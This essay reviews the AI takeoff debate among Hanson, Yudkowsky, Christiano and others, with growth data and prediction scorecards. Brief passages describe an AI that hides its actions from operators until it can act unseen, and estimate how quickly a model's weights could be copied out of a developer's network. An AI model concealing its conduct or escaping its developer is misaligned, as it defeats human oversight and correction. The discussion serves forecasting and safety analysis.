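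Hanson thought that machines able to do most important mental work as well as people would be enough for very fast growth, even if they were no more intelligent than people and did not improve their own design. An economy could double every month without any one AI being far ahead of the others, so the speed of growth and the size of any one AI's lead are separate questions, which the word "explosion" tends to conflate.

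The forecast depends on very little evidence, because three eras give only two jumps in the growth rate. The growth rate for foraging comes largely from two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about four million when farming began, and the assumption that growth in between was fairly steady. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledges that the data on the foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

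The estimate of a week to a month also doesn't follow from a doubling time of 15 years, which gives about three weeks to three months when divided by 250 and by 60. The shorter range fits an estimate in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, that the industrial economy was still speeding up and would eventually double every 6.3 years. That doubling time gives about nine days to five and a half weeks.

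That estimate came from one of two curves that Hanson fitted to the same 54 data points. He preferred a curve with three eras and gradual or sudden transitions between them. It suggested a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump the next one resembled. The other curve, a sum of four exponential terms, gave 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Both had the same number of adjustable parameters and fitted almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. So the data are consistent with anything from nine days to four years, a factor of about 160.

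Timing was also hard to pin down. If the industrial era lasted as many doublings as farming or foraging did, Hanson's preferred curve put its end in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. The other curve's dates included 1963, 2032 and 2066. In the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. A later forecast, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, allows for a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, and for doubling every few months or faster afterward.

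*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that no clear rule of inference justifies extending a trend of this kind. To find out whether a huge nuclear bomb on New York would cause human extinction, we would work out the effects of the explosion rather than start with the history of economic growth. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. But Hanson's record shows that growth rates have risen enormously before, so steady growth over the past century is weak evidence that they can't do so again.

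### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky first replied that some events have no useful precedent. Before life began, nothing in the universe copied itself and passed on its successful errors, so nobody could have predicted squirrels by extending earlier trends. The first replicator also had nothing to trade with, and its descendants took over. He thought an AI able to redesign itself would be a comparable break with the past.

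Hanson replied that very different things can still have relevant features in common. The relevant features of a hammer, for example, are its length and the mass of its head if we want to know how hard it hits, but its colour and texture if we want to know whether it would look good on a wall. He thought research on innovation and growth had identified the features that matter for a new technology. He also thought this research had proved useful in many past cases, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization had not.

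Yudkowsky also thought Hanson was wrong to plot output against time, because such charts come from a period in which human brains hardly changed. He wanted to plot what a process produces against the thinking that goes into it, and then ask what happens when the product does the thinking. He also thought different inventions should have different effects, so it made no sense to him to predict that the economy would double every month with either intelligence-enhancing drugs or self-improving AI. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the economy's doubling time down to about seven years, whereas a self-improving AI could do far more than double the economy every month.

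Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over whatever the next great innovation turned out to be. That is a fair defence, but it limits the estimate's use, because we should move away from an average once we know which innovation is coming. Hanson had a better point about competition, since at that stage of their exchange Yudkowsky's theory covered how fast a mind might improve but not how unequal the competitors would be.

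Yudkowsky filled this gap later in 2008 by arguing that AIs would find it hard to trade improvements. The AI projects of the time had such different designs that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design might form different concepts of an apple, and then neither could read what the other had built on its concept. Improvements would therefore stay with the AI that made them. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as designs usually do once a technology is in use. Early cars, for example, varied enough to include steam-powered ones. Unlike most of the debate, this disagreement could be tested against the next fifteen years of AI development.

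### Whose predictions were better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to judge whose predictions were better in these disagreements. To avoid cherry-picking, its author used only the roughly 700-page book of the debate and mostly kept to repeated claims that later events bear on strongly. For each claim, he asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. One claim was about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of common-sense facts by hand.

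| Yudkowsky's position | Hanson's position | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc will not work | Cyc is promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Emulation is slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Designs will converge and make this easier | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI will mostly stay with it | Improvements will spread | Hanson |
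| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Computing power and content matter most | Hanson |
| A good design can do without most human knowledge | Accumulated knowledge matters a great deal | Unclear |
| A few big insights will be enough | Progress needs many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

The post concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, most clearly on computing power. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But modern AI began when researchers ran fairly old methods on much more powerful hardware. According to one commenter, algorithms became about 44 times as efficient by one measure between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Others thought this understated the importance of ideas,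 since researchers in 2008 could not have used the extra hardware well without knowing what to run on it.

Readers disagreed most about whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. The post sides with Hanson on this point because nearly everyone now uses the same basic design, the transformer, and because developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky because developers usually train a new large language model from scratch, and because averaging two models' internal numbers works only if the models share the early part of their training. Another commenter pointed out that hobbyists were already passing skills from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on text that GPT-4 had written.

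Yudkowsky seems to have been largely right that minds would not swap thoughts directly, but Hanson's argument does not depend on this. A rival can catch up by reading about a new method, hiring someone who knows it or training on the leader's output. Knowledge has spread between AI developers in all three ways, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

The evidence on content is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view that human knowledge counts for little. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. GPT-4 is a much broader system, and its developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written. So Hanson was right that content matters,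 but Cyc was the wrong way to get it. Training on so much text also weakens his argument, because a single project can now absorb in one training run much of the knowledge he expected to accumulate slowly, although its main rivals can do the same.

Yudkowsky has since claimed another success. He recalls arguing that one general design would do well in many fields, as GPT-3 later did, and says that Hanson's view did not allow for such a system. The post's author searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered, that humans can design cars without a special brain area for it, but could not find it. Yudkowsky did say that an AI as good as people at biology research could learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the AI's breadth, not the simplicity of its design.

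A reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared predictions like these to astrology, because even after the events people still disagree about what the predictions meant. That comparison is too harsh for the clearer predictions. One commenter judged Yudkowsky more accurate about how soon AI would advance and how general its designs would be, and Hanson more accurate about computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the whole world, which seems about right. But this record mostly covers years in which people did the research, so we can't infer from it whether knowledge would keep spreading in the same way once AIs did most of the research.

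### When gains would stay inside one project

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman works out the conditions under which self-improvement would leave one project in control. Self-improvement has to be the fastest way for the AI to get better. If the AI could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would depend on everyone else's. The leading project also has to keep its algorithms secret. If developers share or license them, anyone with enough money can build an equally good AI.

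Hoffman then combines the two ideas in a simple model. An AI's ability rises with *S*ᵅ*H*ᵝ, where *S* is the software it writes for itself, *H* is the hardware it has to buy, and α and β are the weights on each. The AI can spend its effort on improving its software or on earning money for hardware. It grows fastest if it puts α / (α + β) of its effort into software. If the two weights are equal, it spends half its effort on each, even if hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work pays better.

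Unlike Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement", an AI in this model does a great deal of paid work and buys a lot of hardware. But trade does not necessarily slow it down. If α + β is 1, its ability grows exponentially, and if the sum is greater than 1, its ability in theory becomes infinite in a finite time. An AI that could borrow enough money for its hardware could spend all its effort on software. Hoffman assumes that hardware is for sale and better software is not, so the model shows what follows if a project keeps its software secret, but not whether it could.

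So far, leading developers have not kept their advantage for long. No company led in general capability throughout the period from 2024 to mid-2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Open models are those whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. At the present pace of progress, four months is very little time to take over the world economy. But estimates like this can only compare models that outsiders can test, so they may miss a lead that a company has not made public.

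A short lead in time could also become a very large lead in ability. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI begins to do its research, and its pace rises tenfold. Over the next four months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace, which is about the time from the release of GPT-4 to July 2026. A rival that has not sped up only reaches the point where the leader started. If the rival then speeds up tenfold too, it remains four months behind on the calendar, but those four months now represent 40 months of progress at the old pace. If it does not speed up, the gap widens by another nine months of old progress every month.

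Hanson's argument therefore depends on the research speed-up spreading to rivals, as well as the results. This is likely if the leader sells access to its best AI, because rivals can use it in their own research and train their own models on what it writes. A leader that keeps the AI to itself prevents both, but gives up income it may need for hardware. Rivals could still hire its staff or find the same methods themselves.

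## Christiano's view that change will be fast but continuous

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argues that no AI system will get far ahead of the systems that came just before it, whereas Hanson argued that no AI project would get far ahead of its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's later blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then argued with Christiano about it in an online chat. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange that November (MIRI, 2021).

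Christiano observes that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly less intelligent. He claims that this earlier AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much as the more intelligent one, because people are trying to profit from each step. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, he supposes that a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

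Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He thinks that if an AI could FOOM in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. He guessed that from then on AI's impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

Continuous change could still be very fast. Christiano suggested that AI might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the whole series would be over within a year of the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able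 to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano gives about a one in three chance that takeoff will be fast rather than gradual.

### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement precise. In a slow takeoff, world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. The table shows these doubling times as annual growth rates.

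| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 23 years | 3% |

The last row roughly matches how fast the world economy is growing in 2026. Growth of 19% a year would be about six times as fast, and world output has never grown nearly that fast. Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial era, the fastest so far, at about 15 years. Even China's economy took six or seven years to double during its boom.

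The word "slow" is therefore misleading. AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's test with the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by these definitions.

Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. In one near miss, world output doubled between 1300 and 1600 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before that. The case does not strictly count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

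Christiano also described his view as "slower takeoff means faster progress", because weaker AI would already be having large effects before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because the effects come earlier only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect later. Counting from 2021, they expected large effects later than Yudkowsky did.

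### Why Yudkowsky expects output to stay flat

Yudkowsky mainly predicted that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was therefore happy to argue that the economy would not double in any four-year period before then.

One of his reasons is that small improvements in a technology can make a large difference to what it can do. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also returned to the nuclear pile, which a tiny change can push past its threshold. He then described an AI that wants to do something its operators would stop. It would wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing and act once it was sure of hiding everything, so a small gain in ability would lead to a sudden change in behaviour. He also cited the gap between chimpanzees and people, though Christiano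 thinks that gap arose because evolution was not selecting for technology.

Thresholds like these are possible, but growth just past one can be slow, as it was in Fermi's pile. An AI could similarly cross the threshold for self-sustaining improvement and then need months to complete each round.

Yudkowsky's second reason is regulation. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay came from bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He thought much the same about houses and aircraft. The company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

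Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some places might refuse to build such things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He conceded, however, that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. The continuous change he expects depends on people using each system roughly as soon as it becomes useful, and regulation or caution could prevent that.

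Yudkowsky also expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, perhaps built on an idea that others had neglected. He gave AlphaGo as an example because it broke the trend in Go performance with little new technology. Christiano thought that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. Once an industry is spending heavily, its leading projects have already made the easy gains. When the two discussed AlphaGo with Cotra six days later, Christiano still thought that Yudkowsky was exaggerating its jump. But he said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

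*Foom & Doom 1* makes a newer version of the argument from neglect. It predicts that a different kind of AI will replace large language models, and that getting it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Takeoff would then be extremely sharp even without self-improvement. The post acknowledges that this estimate is unusual and very unlike the history of language models. Still, the argument shows a weakness in Christiano's reply, which depends on how broadly we define a field. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight if we include balloons and airships, but few were working on aeroplanes. Similarly, many people work on AI today, but few may be working on the approach that matters most.

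### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men appealed to history. Christiano thought most technologies had developed as he described, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky replied with more exceptions. He asked, for example, which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and carried out 10% as many transactions.

Examples chosen during an argument are weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is more systematic. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800 units, the gain equals 100 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

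The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them. In most cases the earlier trend was too noisy, short or irregular for the jump to be a clear break. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century on at least one measure, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) included such a jump.

That percentage is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. They also warned of many minor errors in the data. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. For comparison, it assumes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which lowers the share to 8%.

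The causes of the jumps are more useful than the percentages. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) explains how a threshold produced one of them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far without stopping until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped, although the speed and range of aircraft had both improved step by step. This supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, but someone following the range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming.

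Other jumps support Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Grace left open whether jumps towards a goal are rarer when more effort is directed at it, the question that matters most for Christiano's argument.

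The size of a jump also depends on the expected trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of one that was already accelerating. Christiano expects growth to accelerate in this way, so a change that would look like a sharp break to someone extending today's growth rate could look continuous to him. Jumps can mark the start of faster progress. In 15 of the trends the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity.

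Only two of the 38 trends were about AI. Neither chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 nor error rates in an image recognition contest from 2010 to 2012 had a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress. A jump of four years would not have counted in the study, but it could give one AI developer a decisive lead.

### Why output may not settle the disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but wanted the bet to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win this bet until the world ended.

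The four-year test has the same problem. A laboratory might build an AI that rapidly improves itself while firms elsewhere are still learning to use last year's products. World output would look normal until after the event the test was supposed to warn of.

A four-year doubling would not prove Yudkowsky wrong about FOOM either. He imagined an AI of limited ability that persuades voters to allow open borders and more house building, which doubles world output over four years. A different system could then FOOM, so Yudkowsky's main fear could come true even after Christiano's test had come out in Christiano's favour.

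AI could also fail the test while improving at a steady rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might be a tiny part of the economy until shortly before transforming it. A reply to the post considers a case where AI can replace people completely and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the economy. Ordinary growth makes up the difference, so this case just passes the test.

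If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI would have made the economy only about an eighth larger, so this would count as a fast takeoff even though AI's output had grown at a constant rate.

### What progress since 2021 shows

Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. In 2021 he thought Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, was not yet useful. Coding assistants have since gone from suggesting a few lines to writing and testing whole programs, and companies have sold many versions along the way. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two. Steady improvement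 is therefore better evidence for Christiano's view, because he had specifically predicted it.

He was less accurate about money. He suggested that revenue from Codex might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would bring it to $320 million at most by 2026. AI coding products already earn far more than that. He also expected competitors to erode the lead of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, but Nvidia kept its lead as demand soared. Evidently one company can stay well ahead in a crowded and very profitable industry, at least for some years.

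This record covers the period before the takeoff that they disagree about. World output has not accelerated noticeably, so a takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun. Yudkowsky said that his more confident predictions were about what happens once AI is well past human ability. Product releases also show only what companies choose to sell. As Christiano noted, the size of each step partly reflects arbitrary decisions about when to release products, so a smooth series of releases could hide a jump inside a laboratory.

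The test also becomes harder to meet the sooner superintelligence arrives. If world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double by the end of 2028. So anyone who expects superintelligence by then should probably expect Christiano's test to fail, even if AI reaches that level in small steps.

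## Objections from the nature of intelligence and of language models

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expect AI to become far more capable than people, but disagree about how. Other critics doubt that intelligence is something a machine could increase by working on itself. Since about 2023, some have also argued that large language models in particular are the wrong kind of machine to improve themselves this way.

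### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning library Keras, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it very far by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

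One of Chollet's arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance from previous throws. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), which is about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred throws, it predicts the 73% coin nearly as well as the first rule does, and it also works on coins with other biases. A person is more general still, and would notice if a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

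None of these methods has any advantage on throws without a pattern. The theorem gives patternless worlds the same weight as worlds like ours, so it doesn't rule out one mind being much more general than another in our world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it was "not a promising sign", though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

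Chollet argues that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with very high IQs do not gain correspondingly great power over the world. Yudkowsky answered that because children grew up among other people, natural selection did not favor minds that could manage without them, though an engineer might still be able to build one.

He argued that geniuses have almost the same brain as everyone else. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population carries each part, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complicated mental machinery is therefore common to the whole species. We can learn little from the best human about what a different design could do, just as we can learn little from the cleverest chimpanzee about whether people can build rockets. This is a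 good reply to the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible or useless, but it doesn't show how hard such a design would be to find.

Some of Chollet's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 he described every AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", which is no longer true. He later designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that each follow an unstated rule, to test whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet calls it the most basic test of this ability and treats failure as a sign of almost no such ability. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's deliberately low standard, AI now has some general ability to solve new problems.

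Chollet's argument about bottlenecks has held up better. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science, which he thinks has needed ever more effort to keep progressing at a steady pace.

Yudkowsky answered that world output has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but could do no new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times as fast. If they instead kept their ordinary brains and got computers 1,000 times as fast, he guessed it would be at most five times as fast. So he accepted that bottlenecks could absorb 95% of the gain or more. But at 50 times the usual speed, a year of research would take about a week, so Chollet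 needed to show that bottlenecks are severe, not just that they exist.

*Lossy self-improvement* applies a similar argument to language models. It predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will increase waste and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. It still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

### Drexler's alternative to the self-rewriting agent

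In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) cites Chollet's essay as an example of complacency. He thinks people dismiss the intelligence explosion too easily because they assume it needs an AI agent that rewrites itself. He proposes a different route, in which many separate AI services gradually automate AI research, and calls the result comprehensive AI services.

AI research consists of different tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs an AI that can do everything. Suppose that one service writes training code and another tests the resulting models. A better testing service helps developers pick a better model, which they use to replace the old code-writing service. The next round of development goes faster, although neither service has altered itself.

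Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. In people the two go together, but developers can train a system and then release a fixed version that no longer learns. They can collect experience from thousands of copies, train an improved version centrally and test it before anyone uses it. A translation service would gain nothing from being able to design its own successor.

Like Christiano, Drexler expects any self-improving agent to have weaker predecessors that are already useful. Developers would use these to speed up ordinary research, and would have little reason to build them into one opaque agent and let it modify itself.

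AI development still accelerates in this picture, even without a single agent driving it. Drexler describes automated research as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and expects feedback to tighten until AI develops at a pace with "no obvious limits". He thinks people would direct this process mainly by describing what they want and judging the results, which need not slow the basic research. He doesn't estimate how fast this would happen, so his view is compatible with an acceleration lasting months or years.

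Developing AI as a set of services doesn't guarantee that power would be widely spread. One company could own all the services and keep the gains to itself. Drexler also expects that somebody will build self-directed agents unless others prevent it, and that good AI services would make such agents easier to build. He hopes that by then the world would have strong AI-based security.

Language models partly support Drexler's view. He had expected many specialised systems, but a single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and by 2023 he accepted that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought. But improving AI still takes a whole research organisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the improvement loop as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*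 (2026) points out that agents already make products such as training code more efficient, but that this doesn't make the research process more efficient unless someone uses the agents to improve that process too.

### How much room physics leaves

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues on engineering grounds that FOOM within days or hours is unlikely. He thinks the valid arguments on both sides are mostly about efficiency. Once a design has reached the best available trade-off, engineers can improve one feature only by giving up some of another. Larger wings, for example, give an aircraft more lift but also more drag at high speed. If the human brain is close to the best trade-off for computing, as Cannell believes, an AI could not become vastly better than a brain just by redesigning itself, and would also need a lot more energy and hardware.

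Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has about 100 trillion connections. If each connection passed one signal a second, a rough estimate is that a signal would use 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 70 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. But a signal also has to travel some distance and remain distinguishable from noise. The remaining room for improvement is hard to determine because it depends on how much energy this requires.

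Cannell compares the fear of FOOM to the Manhattan Project physicists' worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which they checked by calculation. He complains that nobody has described FOOM in enough technical detail for a similar check, though he accepts that publishing such a description might be dangerous. He also withholds some of his own evidence because it would amount to searching for a design for an AI capable of FOOM. His position is consistent, but it means outsiders can't fully check his case either.

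Even if Cannell is right about the brain, the limit applies to computation per unit of energy, not to total computation. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Energy efficiency also does not determine how capable a mind can be, since people are far more capable than chimpanzees although their brains are made of much the same kinds of cells. Cannell's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that goes from human level to superintelligence on a few computers in a basement than against one run by a large company that keeps adding hardware.

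### Slow, expensive and hard to move

Around the time of GPT-4's release, sceptics pointed to the practical limits of language models, which were slow and expensive to run. Their weights were so large that a model could hardly copy itself across the internet without leaving traces, and could not run on hijacked home computers.

The objection about cost was already weak for ordinary use in mid-2023, when OpenAI charged about ten cents for 750 words from GPT-4. Someone typing 75 words a minute would take ten minutes to write that much, so an hour's worth of typing cost about 60 cents. Later models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes each answer cost more, but the price is still small for work that would take an expert hours. Cost remains a good reason to doubt that a small, secret project could train and run a leading model.

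The speed of language models is a better objection to Yudkowsky's version of events. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. A model that wrote 100 words a second would be 80 times as fast as our typist. That is a large advantage, but far less than the millionfold one Yudkowsky calculated from the speed of processors. Developers can run thousands of copies side by side, but Yudkowsky ranked extra copies as the least valuable way to use more computing power.

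The size of the weights matters less. Copying a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Someone watching the network might well notice, but the transfer is not difficult, and people routinely download large open models. In any case, this objection is about an AI escaping from its developer, and an AI can help design its successor without escaping.

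One commenter who raised most of these points in 2023 conceded that a human-level language model might make research ten times as fast. He therefore doubted a sudden takeover more than he doubted that AI would have a large effect.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

A deeper objection is that language models learn by imitating people. In the first stage of training, a model reads human text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to whatever word the writer used next. It scores best by matching human writing exactly, including the mistakes. If half of all writers get a puzzle wrong, a perfect predictor also gets it wrong half the time. Progress from this kind of training should therefore slow somewhere near the level of human experts, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far past that level. People who accepted this argument generally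 expected a few years of transformative growth rather than a takeoff lasting weeks.

The argument that imitating people limits a model to human ability has some force, but it always had gaps. A model that imitated every expert would know more fields than any one person does. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist reporting a measurement only has to read it off an instrument, while a model predicting the number has to work it out.

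The more important gap is that developers don't have to stop at imitation. They can give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum, a proof or a program that must pass certain tests, and let it make many attempts. A checker marks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The model can learn a method that no person wrote down, because training reinforces whatever passes the check. AlphaGo Zero learned in much this way, using the rules of Go to determine which side had won, and became superhuman in three days.

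This method needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance of any success in 500 is only about one in 2,000, so there is usually nothing to learn from. Training on human text helps because it enables the model to solve many problems at least occasionally. As the model improves, developers can move on to harder ones.

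The same idea also works without changing the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. They have discovered new algorithms, which a model that could only repeat what people had written would not have found. Developers have used some of these algorithms in building AI.

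Some sceptics in 2023 expected little from combining language models with this kind of training, and thought the models were already levelling off. Both views were wrong. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The scores below come from its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
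| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The o1 model, which OpenAI trained heavily by having it attempt problems and checking whether it succeeded, came out halfway through this period. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before its release and by almost 25 in the 21 months after. Computing power and other factors also changed, so the new training method may not explain all of the difference.

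The index does not show an explosion either. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is faster than before but fairly steady. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 167 is not necessarily a third more intelligent than one that scores 125.8, and, as Chalmers pointed out, growth can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one kind of task do not guarantee broad ability, and that failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not rule out outstanding general intelligence, so sceptics could not infer much from GPT-4's poor play at noughts and crosses.

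A weaker version of the imitation argument still holds. Where success is hard to check, models have to rely more on human examples and judgement, so we should expect them to surpass the best people more slowly. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but finding out whether a research programme or a business plan was a good idea can take years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement might fizzle out partly because evaluation methods can't keep up at the required quality.

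### Models that do not learn from use

Language models also do not normally update their weights while people are using them. A model can keep notes and look things up, but what it works out for one user does not become part of the model. Training it continually on new material is difficult because the new learning can overwrite the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists continual learning among six problems on which it claims language models have made no progress at all. That is too sweeping, since the list also includes generalization, and the ARC-AGI-1 results are evidence of progress there. But developers still release a fixed version and train its replacement separately.

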